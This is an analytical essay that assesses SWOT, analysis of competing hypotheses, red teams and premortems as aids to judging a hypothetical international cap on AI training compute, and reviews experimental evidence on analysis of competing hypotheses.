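# Do structured analytic techniques improve judgments about speculative AI governance proposals?

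## The four techniques and the judgments they are meant to improve

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures for reasoning about an uncertain question. Intelligence agencies, armies and companies teach them to expose hidden assumptions and counter analysts' biases. Four recur in training manuals. A SWOT analysis lists a plan's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in four boxes. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst uses a table to rate each piece of evidence against each possible answer. Devil's advocates and red teams are people assigned to attack the favoured view or plan. In a premortem, people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why.

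Testing whether these techniques improve judgment is harder for some subjects than for others. Many proposals for governing artificial intelligence are speculative, meaning that nobody has tried them and few comparable cases or data exist. A technique that helps people solve a puzzle with a known answer may not help them judge these proposals.

### One proposal, several judgments

In a hypothetical example, a group of governments proposes an international agreement to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips working together in large installations called clusters, so it seems that an outsider could check whether developers keep to the cap. Developers would report their large training runs to an international body, whose inspectors would visit the big clusters to verify the reports. Some arms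 control treaties also rely on declarations and inspections, but they are only a partial comparison because they limit weapons and materials, not computation.

Deciding whether this compute cap is a good idea takes several kinds of judgment. One is a forecast of whether the states with the most chips would join, which can be checked by seeing who signed if governments open the agreement for signature. Another is a forecast of whether inspectors would find breaches, which is harder to check because a missed breach may leave no public trace. Whether the cap would reduce danger is a question of cause and effect. Settling it would require comparing the world with the cap to the same world without it, and only one of the two will exist.

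Some of the agreement's costs can be counted directly, such as inspectors' salaries and delays at data centres. Estimating the rest requires another comparison with a hypothetical world, in which developers trained the larger models and people used them. Finally, whether the agreement is worth having depends on how much weight one gives to safety, the benefits forgone and the intrusion on firms and states, so two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to support it.

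The judgments also depend on one another. A cap that the leading states ignore does little for safety, so an estimate of the danger it removes already depends on assumptions about which states would join and whether violations would be detected. A one-word verdict such as "promising" or "unworkable" hides these judgments and the links between them, which is a fair reason to want a procedure.

### How each procedure runs

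Versions of all four procedures can be found in UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook*, the manual of a US Army school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies. Its SWOT exercise has three steps:

1. Draw four boxes and label them strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats.
2. Brainstorm entries for each box.
3. Consider how far the good and bad consequences reach and how the entries affect one another, and look for mismatches and possible conflicts.

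For the compute cap, a line in the threats box might read: "developers split one large training run across many clusters, each too small to attract an inspector". UFMCS recommends SWOT early in an analysis and credits it with reducing "personal and cultural biases" because it makes people look at a situation from four sides. SWOT doesn't produce a probability or an overall rating, so the group must still form its verdict unaided. It is also harder to apply to a treaty than to a firm. Managers who apply SWOT to their own firm usually treat strengths and weaknesses as internal and opportunities and threats as external, but it is not obvious what counts as internal to an agreement among states. If a signatory cheats, one careful group could list that as a weakness of the agreement and another as a threat to it.

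ACH starts from a different worry. Richards Heuer, who worked at the CIA, set the method out in a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Most analysts, he writes in that chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the available information supports it, and stop looking when it does. The trouble is that most of the supporting information may fit other answers equally well. Heuer's remedy has eight steps, in outline:

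1. List the possible hypotheses, with the help of people who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. Include one's own assumptions, and note what one would expect to see but does not.
3. Make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Go along each row and mark whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
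4. Refine the table. Reword, add or merge hypotheses, and delete evidence that does not help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove hypotheses instead of confirming them.
6. Check how far the conclusion rests on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are relative to one another, and not only the favourite.
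8. Name future events that would show that matters are taking a different course.

The third step, which Heuer thinks analysts most easily misunderstand, depends on diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. He gives the example of a high temperature, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness the patient has, because so many illnesses cause it. For the compute cap, the hypotheses might be that a given state will join and comply, join and secretly train above the limit, or stay out. Its government could publicly welcome the proposal in all three cases, so a row for that evidence would get the same mark in every column and be removed at step four. Heuer's own illustration, with made-up evidence, concerns whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam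 Hussein's public statement is not diagnostic, since he might say one thing and do another. More frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something.

Because the method emphasizes disproof, Heuer ranks hypotheses by their minuses, and the one with the fewest is probably the most likely. Pluses matter far less, since it is easy to list many facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. He treats the count as only a rough ranking. An analyst may replace the marks with numbers by estimating how probable each item of evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Probability theory uses the same estimates but does not combine them by counting minuses.

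The analyst also doesn't have to accept the table's result. Heuer writes, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," and advises analysts who disagree with the result to go back and add whatever factor the table left out. This is sensible advice for a thinking aid, but it means that two analysts who follow the method faithfully may reach different conclusions, and that an analyst with a strong prior view can amend the table until it supports that view.

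A devil's advocate works on a single favoured view and argues against it, whatever he or she believes. In the UFMCS version the advocate:

1. States the favoured view, and then its opposite.
2. Builds the best case for the opposite, first from evidence that was available all along, especially evidence the group had set aside, and then from a search for new evidence.
3. Attacks the original case by pointing to faulty reasons, missing reasons and the unstated assumptions it rests on.

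If the planners of the compute cap believe that inspectors would catch a breach, the advocate might argue that a government that runs its own clusters also controls which areas the inspectors can enter.

A red team is a separate group that attacks a plan or thinks as an opponent would. The manuals do not agree on how much more the term covers. UFMCS applies it to a whole approach to planning with nearly fifty tools, among them SWOT, ACH, devil's advocacy and the premortem. Britain's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) moved away from formal red teams towards a "red team mindset" that any team can bring to its everyday work. For testing a policy the narrower sense is more useful, because one can say whether a separate group did the job or not. Such an exercise runs roughly as follows:

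1. The leadership gives the task to people who did not write the plan.
2. They list the assumptions, stated and unstated, on which the plan depends.
3. They take the part of an opponent and look for ways to defeat the plan.
4. They report what they found, with any alternatives, and the planners revise the plan or defend it.

For the compute cap, the red team might play a ministry that wants a model above the limit and has to hide the training run from inspectors. AI developers also use "red teaming" for a different activity, in which people test a model by trying to make it produce harmful output.

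The premortem is the quickest of the four. The psychologist Gary Klein describes it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) as the reverse of a medical postmortem, held while the patient can still benefit. It goes like this:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason for the failure that comes to mind, including reasons they would normally think it impolite to mention.
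4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

A participant in a premortem on the compute cap might write, "It collapsed in its fourth year, when a new government in one of the main states refused to let the inspectors in." Klein describes similar real cases. At one very large company, an executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project by saying that interest had waned when the chief executive retired. In another session, a team member who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would run for hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the project went on to succeed. These stories show how the exercise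 is supposed to work, by making dissent safe, but not how often it does, because Klein chose them as illustrations and nobody knows what the same teams would have found without it.

UFMCS adds two steps to Klein's version. The group assigns each cause of failure to an owner, who must propose a change to the plan, and it keeps the list of causes and reviews it while the plan is under way.

SWOT produces a list sorted by category, a premortem produces a list of causes of failure, and a devil's advocate or red team produces a set of objections. Only ACH ranks answers by likelihood, and its ordinary form does so without numbers. A researcher who wants to know whether any of the four techniques makes forecasts more accurate therefore has to ask participants for probabilities separately.

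### Origins and official adoption

SWOT comes from corporate planning. *Origins of SWOT Analysis* (Puyt, Lie and colleagues, 2020) traces its beginnings to the planning department of the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1952. Robert Franklin Stewart, one of its pioneers, became head of a planning group at the Stanford Research Institute in 1962 and published a forerunner, the SOFT approach, three years later. Staff planners first collected the values of the firm's stakeholders. Each manager then considered his own activities under four headings: how to safeguard what was satisfactory in present operations, open up opportunities, remove the cause of faults and avert threats. Senior management turned these judgments into statements of the company's purpose. SOFT became SWOT in 1967. The three-step exercise in the Army handbook keeps the four headings but omits both the collection of stakeholders'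 values and the decision about aims.

*Smart Savvy Insightful Analytic Tradecraft to Enable Homeland Security*, a 2012 brief on intelligence work, dates the devil's advocate to 1587, when the Vatican first appointed someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Red teams grew out of military exercises that simulate an adversary. Heuer wrote the articles collected in his book between 1978 and 1986 for readers in the intelligence world, and the CIA published the book in 1999. Klein introduced the premortem to a wide audience of managers in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007, and UFMCS took its version from his earlier book *Sources of Power*.

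Reform of US intelligence after the attacks of September 2001 made several of these methods official. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the Director of National Intelligence, a new post at the head of all the intelligence agencies, 180 days to establish a process for alternative analysis of the agencies' reports, "commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'". It also provided for regular reviews of finished reports to examine, among other things, whether the writers expressed uncertainty properly and separated intelligence from their own assumptions. The act requires alternative analysis only "as appropriate" and mentions no technique other than red-team analysis, although some accounts credit it with making structured analytic techniques compulsory.

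The second instrument is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued in 2007 and replaced with *Analytic Standards* (2015), still the basis of the current version. The directive requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias", and their reports should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. It does not name SWOT, ACH or the premortem, but the agencies covered such techniques in training. The CIA's manual, *A Tradecraft Primer*, presents them as help with incomplete and ambiguous information and with "the inherent limitations of the human mind". The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) issued a companion volume, also called *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), covering the techniques on which it based its foundation courses for analysts. In December 2022, Congress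 legislated for annual training in the analytic standards, in a provision recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*.

Evidence played little part in the spread of these techniques. Heuer's chapter described ACH as a "proven" process, but it supports this with general research on how people think, such as the finding that they are poor at generating all the possible hypotheses. It does not compare analysts who used the table with analysts who did not. Years after the techniques entered training courses, the research organisation RAND observed that the intelligence agencies had made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved analysis.

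### What it can mean to improve a judgment

A manager, an intelligence chief and a psychologist may mean different things when they say a technique "works." ICD 203 distinguishes some of these meanings in its nine standards for analytic work, which include accurate judgment, clear and logical argument, and proper expression of uncertainty. A report can meet any one of these three standards without meeting the others.

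Accuracy is how close judgments come to what happened, or to the known correct answer. For forecasts in the form of probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.7 that a particular state will join the compute cap within five years. If the state joins, the analyst scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays out, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. One score is weak evidence of skill because a sound forecast can be unlucky, so researchers average over many questions. The forecast about joining can be scored once the outcome is known, but an estimate of how much danger the cap removed cannot, because no one can observe what would have happened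 without the cap.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events given those probabilities occur. It is easy to confuse with accuracy. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gives each one a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster gives 0.9 to the seven that happen and 0.1 to the three that do not. She is less well calibrated on this set, since everything she called 90 per cent likely happened, but she has a better average score of 0.01. She could tell the cases apart, which is usually what a decision-maker needs, while the first forecaster knew only the general rate.

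Coherence means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives 0.5 to the possibility that no agreement comes into force, 0.3 to an agreement without one of the leading states, and 0.4 to an agreement with all of them. These cases cover every possibility and do not overlap, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Analysts can find this kind of error without waiting for events, which makes coherence an attractive test for judgments about speculative proposals. But coherent probabilities can still be absurd, as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9 might be for these three cases.

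The purpose named in most of the manuals is to reduce bias, which is narrower than improving accuracy because noise also causes errors. Bias is error that people share in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. If inspections would cost 10 billion dollars and three analysts estimate 14, 15 and 16 billion, their estimates are biased but not very noisy. If they estimate 5, 10 and 15 billion, the group has no overall bias, but its estimates are much noisier. A procedure that removes a shared error but leaves its users many small choices about how to apply it could reduce bias and increase noise.

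Whether lower confidence improves a judgment depends on where the analyst started. People often assume that it does, especially when discussing the premortem, because planners have a reputation for overconfidence. Suppose a premortem moves the analyst's probability that the state will join from 0.7 to 0.5. The Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 if the state stays out, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 if it joins.

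Researchers can also count the reasons people produce, or ask independent judges to rate them. Both measures work without a known outcome, so they suit a proposal without precedent. But a long list isn't necessarily a good one, because a group may add ten far-fetched ways for the compute cap to fail and overlook the likely one.

Clearer reports are a separate gain, which matters more to the reader than to the analyst. ICD 203 ties words to ranges of probability, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent. An official who reads that a state is "likely" to join knows more than one who reads that it "may well" do so. The forecast can still be as wrong as before, and some vagueness remains even when it is right: if the state joins, a forecast of 55 per cent scores about 0.20 and one of 80 per cent scores 0.04. There is a similar case for ACH, since the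 finished table records how the analyst reached a conclusion, and others can dispute it item by item.

The techniques are ultimately meant to improve decisions, but better decisions are the hardest result to measure. A good decision can turn out badly, and people who want different things will disagree about which decisions were good. Decisions can also improve while forecasts stay the same. For example, if a red team persuades the drafters of an agreement to let inspectors examine a cluster's electricity records as well as its halls, cheating may become harder, even though everyone in the group still gives the same probability that the large states will sign.

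## Why the techniques might help and why they might not

One reason the techniques might help is that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once, and a hard question soon involves more. In the chapter before the one on ACH in his book, published by the CIA (1999), Heuer notes that four variables have six possible pairwise relationships and eight variables have 28. He recommends breaking the problem up and writing down the parts, as most people must do to multiply 46 by 78. A written list also tends to grow, because people want to add to it and because less obvious ideas often come once the obvious ones are down.

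Heuer builds on a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin advised Joseph Priestley on how to make a decision. Franklin would list reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then strike out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides until he saw which side was stronger. Heuer extends this to buying a car. The buyer divides 100 per cent among price, styling and other qualities according to their importance, then scores each car on each quality. A couple who disagree can compare their percentages to see where. Two people who disagree about the compute cap could use such a table to learn whether they differ over the forecasts or over how much weight to give safety. A SWOT analysis also sorts considerations into columns, but it doesn't weight them.

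Listing rival explanations can keep an analyst from stopping too early, because filling in a column for each one makes her spend time on answers she would otherwise have skipped. Heuer also separates unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. If planners see no sign that a state intends to cheat on the cap, cheating is only unproven, since a state that cheated competently would leave little evidence. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he reports that people who follow the procedure often become less sure of what they thought they knew, and he considers this a benefit.

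Premortems, devil's advocates and red teams make it easier to voice doubts about a plan. An official who doubts that inspections will work may look disloyal if she says so at a planning meeting. In a premortem, the leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, so people are expected to raise problems and look bad if they have none. The advocate's assigned role and the red team's separateness give similar cover. This benefit depends on someone already having a doubt and keeping quiet about it. Making it easier to speak does little for a group in which nobody has noticed the flaw.

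### The practitioners' defence

The last argument, which many practitioners think is the most important, is that other people can check a visible chain of reasoning. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, calls the techniques "thinking tools" and argues that critics who ask whether the techniques raise accuracy misunderstand their main purpose. A commander who can see the assumptions and the rejected alternatives can judge how solid an assessment is. An expert's unaided verdict may sound convincing, but the commander has no way to test it. Reviewers can also use the written record later to help the analyst improve.

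Intelligence analysts have made similar points when researchers wanted to score their forecasts. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010) paraphrase several of them in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*. Some say good analysis gives policymakers understanding and options, so accuracy is secondary. Others say early warnings are useful even if they often prove wrong, because waiting for certainty would make them too late.

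Part of this defence holds even if the forecasts are inaccurate. A minister deciding about the compute cap is better off knowing that the estimate assumes nobody can hide a large cluster. But Gustafson also says that the discipline lowers the risk of catastrophic misjudgment, which is a claim about accuracy in the cases that matter most. He suggests that structured work may explain why American and British analysts foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when the French and Germans did not, and that a lack of it may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. These are two cases chosen after the event, and the four governments may also have had different intelligence about Ukraine.

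The claim that the techniques provide insight has a different weakness, since the evidence for it comes mostly from the people who used them. Lehner and colleagues collect findings on how poorly people judge their own performance. In one survey, 93 per cent of American drivers thought themselves better than average. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, political analysts misremembered their forecasts as closer to what had happened, by around 10 to 15 per cent. A team that feels wiser after a red-team exercise may be right, but the feeling is poor evidence. Lehner and colleagues conclude that the harder it is to judge accuracy case by case, the more an agency needs to score forecasts systematically. That advice suits an agency with hundreds of forecasts better than a group judging one treaty.

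In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) recommend keeping established methods such as red-team analysis and adding numerical estimates of uncertainty and carefully framed forecasting questions. This makes sense if the established methods are good at bringing out considerations but poor at turning them into probabilities.

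### What a count of minuses leaves out

In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give a small example of how ACH can go wrong. In the version they describe, the analyst rates each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or not applicable, and then adds up only the negative ratings. Hypothesis A has the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's total is −2 and B's is −1, so B ranks first, although four of the five items favour A.

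Bayes' rule weighs each item of the same evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the item's probability if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probabilities below are illustrative and were chosen to fit the ratings.

| Item | Rating for A | Rating for B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true | Likelihood ratio |
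|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the items are independent of one another, the analyst multiplies the ratios:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × 2 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = odds before × 6

Starting from even odds, A is now six times as likely as B. If one of the two must be true, A's probability is 6/7, or about 0.86. The analyst who counts minuses has picked B, which has a probability of about 0.14.

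The first four ratios multiply to 12, so the count would be right to favour B only if item 5 were more than twelve times as likely under B as under A. Evidence that strong exists, and Heuer is right that one strongly inconsistent fact can outweigh many consistent ones. But he discounted the pluses because some facts fit almost any hypothesis, and those facts have ratios near 1, so they barely change the product. An ACH analyst has also deleted them at step four, so many of the remaining pluses are in the table because they help to separate the hypotheses. Ignoring those pluses at step five discards useful evidence. Counting only the minuses also favours vague hypotheses, since a hypothesis that predicts little gets zeros and is hard to contradict.

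Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan disproves "all swans are white". But intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary report rarely settles them.

ACH also leaves out the starting odds, because no step requires the analyst to ask about the base rate, meaning how common each kind of case is. Suppose the analyst knew, before looking at the evidence, that cases like A were a tenth as common as cases like B. The evidence would then raise the odds of A from 0.1 to 0.6, a probability of about 0.38, and B would still be more likely. The ACH ranking would be the same whatever the starting odds of A.

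The method also does not correct for items that depend on one another, so one doubt that appears in three rows of an ACH table gives a hypothesis three minuses. If items 1, 2 and 4 all repeat one ministry's press release, they should count as one item with a ratio of 2, and the combined ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. Bayes' rule does not detect the repetition either, but an analyst who uses it properly has to ask how probable the second item is once she has seen the first.

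The most basic gap is that the instructions never define "consistent". Mandel and colleagues list several possible meanings, including the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. These probabilities can differ widely. Unusually heavy electricity use at a data centre is very likely if a state is secretly training a model above the cap, but secret training may still be an unlikely explanation for heavy use, since ordinary business also consumes power. One careful analyst could therefore enter 2 where another enters −1. A third might rate the evidence by how closely it resembles her picture of a cheating state, and judging by resemblance is one of the mental shortcuts the techniques are supposed to correct.

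The techniques also have trouble when someone may be hiding evidence. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, imagines an analyst asking whether India is secretly testing nuclear weapons. With six invented items of evidence, counting the items that contradict each hypothesis favours natural earthquakes. His own method adds up the analyst's ratings of how well each hypothesis explains each item, and it favours concealed testing. He chose the ratings himself, so the example does not show which method is right more often. A story about concealment can also be stretched to explain almost any observation. Heuer had used India's 1998 nuclear tests to make the opposite point, that ACH would have led analysts to ask whether they could expect to see preparations that India was hiding. But Heuer was discussing how analysts gather evidence, while Niemoczynski is criticising how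 they score it.

The same problem arises with the compute cap. Suppose inspectors have a 0.2 probability of catching a secret training run in any one year. The probability of a year without a discovery is then 0.8 if the state is cheating and 1 if it is complying, a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favour of compliance. An ACH analyst would probably mark the clean year as consistent with both hypotheses and delete the row. But five clean years, if independent, give a combined ratio of about 3, which is useful evidence. If the state has a site that inspectors never visit, the years are not independent and the fifth clean year adds almost nothing.

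Heuer's option of entering probabilities instead of marks addresses some of this. An analyst who uses it and multiplies the ratios avoids the error, but she also replaces ACH's distinctive scoring rule with Bayes' rule. The remaining steps, listing rival hypotheses and comparing them row by row, are easier to defend. Mandel and colleagues expected that rating every piece of evidence against every hypothesis might help analysts see which evidence was useful. They did not expect it to make probabilities more accurate, and in their experiment it did not.

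### Bias in the other direction, and noise

In 2018, Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock raised two objections that apply to the whole family of techniques. One is that biases come in opposed pairs. A person can be overconfident or underconfident, and can cling to an old view or drop it too readily. Training that warns against only one bias in a pair may lead people to overcorrect into the other.

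Forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit show that the danger is real. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that the unit made with numerical probabilities between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the correct side of 0.5 in 94 per cent of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 0.75 to 0.9, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, although Mandel and Barnes fitted this correction to the same forecasts on which they tested it.

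A premortem that lowers confidence makes underconfident analysts less accurate. An analyst who assigns a probability of 0.75 to events that happen nine times in ten has an average Brier score of about 0.11, and lowering her forecasts to 0.6 worsens it to 0.18.

The Canadian result doesn't show that people who judge AI policy are underconfident. Professionals made those forecasts, which covered matters such as whether a country would launch a war within six months and looked about a year ahead at most. The political experts in Tetlock's study, by contrast, were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes add that overconfidence usually does more damage in intelligence work, which is a reason to accept some excess caution. That reason is weaker for the compute cap, where too much doubt could block a useful agreement and too little could produce a useless one. A group needs to know which way it errs, but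 Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, observe that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so can't tell.

Analysts may also not have much of the confirmation bias that ACH is meant to correct. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* cites two earlier studies that found little sign of it in British analysts.

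The other objection from Chang and his co-authors concerns noise. Even in a step-by-step procedure, people make different judgments at each step, and those differences carry into the next. Someone analysing the compute cap with three hypotheses and ten items of evidence must choose the hypotheses and items, make thirty ratings, and then decide which rows to delete. In the example with hypotheses A and B, changing either A's last rating from −2 to −1 or one of B's zeros to −1 turns B's lead into a tie, so two analysts who agree about nearly everything can report different rankings.

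This objection also applies to Bayes' rule. If each of the five ratios is typically off by a factor of 1.5, independently and in either direction, their product is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. Odds of 6 to 1 could as easily have come out at 2.4 to 1 or 15 to 1, which would change the probability of A from 0.86 to 0.71 or 0.94. All three probabilities favor A, but the second decimal place in 0.86 means very little.

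Experiments are needed to find out whether a technique adds more noise than it removes. Unaided judgments also vary, and a shared table might make analysts' judgments more alike by ensuring that they all consider the same items. An easy remedy for noise is to have several people work separately and average their answers, which cancels independent errors but not errors they all share.

### What a proposal without precedent adds

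These problems would arise even in judging a routine question. A speculative policy has further features that make the techniques harder to use, though they affect some techniques more than others.

Diagnostic evidence is scarce, which hurts ACH most. A government's actions so far are mostly about as likely whether or not it would join a compute cap, so most rows of the table drop out at step four. Heuer lets analysts list their own assumptions as evidence, and with few facts available, the assumptions may fill the table. The result would then be the group's prior opinion in a more impressive form. With so little evidence, an analyst who applies Bayes' rule will stay close to her starting odds, but ACH does not require her to state them. Those odds are also hard to set, because arms control treaties, trade agreements and aviation safety rules would each suggest a different figure for how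 often states join and comply.

Analysts also cannot list every possible outcome, and this again weakens ACH most because it ranks only the hypotheses in the table. Developers might, for example, learn to build equally dangerous models with far less computation, so that the cap protected nobody even if every state obeyed it. If no one thought of that outcome, the table has no column for it. Adding a column for "something else" does not help much, because nobody can say how probable a piece of evidence would be under an unspecified hypothesis. The column therefore gets no minuses and may rank first. An incomplete list does less harm to a premortem or a red team, whose purpose is to add possibilities.

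People respond to a policy, and this causes the most trouble for the premortem. The planners imagine a failure, strengthen the plan against it and finish. If they require reports from every cluster above a certain size, a developer who wants to avoid the cap can build clusters just below it, but the premortem ends before the planners consider that response. A red team can play the developer's next move if the organisers run more than one round, though its members still have to guess how a real opponent thinks. Responses also make forecasts harder to score. Analysts told Lehner and colleagues that a predicted event may fail to happen because policymakers read the prediction and acted on it.

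Disagreement about values is a bigger problem for SWOT than for the other techniques, because its users must sort every entry into good or bad before they discuss how much it matters. For example, giving inspectors access to private data centres is a strength to someone who fears secret training and a weakness to someone who fears industrial espionage. A group can list it as both, but that doesn't resolve the disagreement. Heuer's weighted table handles such disagreements better, because each person can enter a different weight and see whether the result changes.

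Lack of feedback hurts devil's advocates and red teams most. They produce objections, and a group learns which kinds of objection deserve attention only by finding out which ones proved correct. Mandel and Barnes mention weather forecasters and bridge players as experts whose probabilities are very well calibrated, and both soon learn whether they were right. Someone who attacks the compute cap may wait a decade to find out, and meanwhile the group will tend to reward whoever argued best. Gustafson hopes that analysts will learn from a written record, but that also depends on knowing how things turned out.

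The last difficulty remains even after the policy has run for years, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Suppose the cap comes into force and no disaster follows over the next decade. The cap may have prevented a disaster, or none may have been coming. The absence of a disaster fits both hypotheses equally well, so it would get the same mark in each column of an ACH table. Evidence about the steps between the cap and its intended effect could help a little to distinguish the hypotheses, for instance if a developer had cancelled a large training run because of the cap and researchers later found that models of that size were dangerous. To look for such evidence, analysts need an account of how the cap is supposed to reduce danger, and none of the four techniques requires them to write one.

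## Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses

ACH ignores supporting evidence when it ranks hypotheses, and none of its steps requires a base rate. Analysts might work around these faults in practice, or filling in a table might help them more than the scoring rule hurts them. Researchers have tested this by giving people a problem, having some of them use ACH, and comparing the results. The most informative trial is Mandel and colleagues' experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, because its task had a correct numerical answer.

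The analysts were on a training course at their own organisation. On average, they were 28 years old and had 14 months' experience in the job. A randomly chosen half took the organisation's half-day ACH class before the test and had to work through the method's eight steps. The other half could use any approach and took the class afterwards.

### The four-tribe task

The problem was set in Zuma, an invented region with four tribes. The analysts' government had captured an inhabitant at random and given him a truth serum, so the analysts did not have to consider whether he was lying. They had to judge which tribe he came from. Their briefing gave each tribe's share of the population and the percentage of each tribe that had each of twelve attributes. For example, 90 per cent of the Conda and the Dengo are under 40, but only 10 per cent of the Acanda and the Bango are. The man had six of the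 attributes and lacked the other six. He was under 40 and had a job, for instance, but did not practise a religion.

Bayes' rule gives the correct answer from these figures. It multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the proportion of the tribe that matches the man on each attribute. For the Conda, the factors for age and religion are both 0.9, the latter because only 10 per cent of them practise a religion. Dividing each tribe's product by the sum of all four gives the probabilities.

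| Tribe | Share of population | Probability of the man's twelve attributes in that tribe (per million) | Share × probability | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 0.05 | 9.3 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Bango | 0.20 | 4.1 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Conda | 0.30 | 8.5 | 2.56 | 0.46 |
| Dengo | 0.45 | 3.8 | 1.71 | 0.31 |

The man's attributes fit the Acanda slightly better than the Conda. An analyst who weighed all twelve attributes correctly but overlooked that only one inhabitant in twenty is Acanda would have given the Acanda a probability of about 0.36 and the Conda 0.33, and so named the wrong tribe. The calculation also assumes that the attributes are independent within each tribe, which the analysts were not told. Mandel and colleagues found no sign that any analyst had considered whether the attributes overlapped.

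Each analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes, and the researchers calculated the average gap between these probabilities and the correct ones. This mean absolute error was 0.26 in the ACH group and 0.21 in the other group. With 25 people in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the trial does not prove that ACH does harm. But the data are compatible with differences from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it, so a worthwhile benefit on this task is unlikely.

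Both groups did badly. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each of the four hypotheses a 25 per cent probability would have had an error of about 0.135, and one who copied the population shares would have had an error of about 0.095.

Much of the error came from probabilities that were too high overall. The four probabilities should sum to 1, but they summed to 1.77 on average in the ACH group and 1.54 in the other, a difference that could again be due to chance. The totals were much closer to 1 when analysts judged only whether the man was hostile (Acanda or Conda) or friendly (Bango or Dengo), at 0.95 with ACH and 0.98 without. People tend to assign more probability in total when a possibility is split into named parts, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. ACH tells analysts to list every hypothesis but has no step for checking that the probabilities sum to 1.

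ACH also made no real difference to how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, which a defender could say is all the method claims to do. Mandel and colleagues correlated each analyst's ordering of the tribes with the correct ordering. The average correlation was low in both groups, at 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without.

ACH did produce one clear gain, which Mandel and colleagues had predicted. The analysts rated how useful each attribute was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with probability gain, which measures how much knowing an attribute improves the chance of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group.

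The better ratings did not lead to better answers, though. Untrained analysts who rated usefulness well tended to have smaller errors, but among the ACH analysts the two were almost unrelated. The researchers had not expected this and want the finding replicated. They tentatively suggest that ACH has people go through the table one item at a time and then combine the items only by counting minuses.

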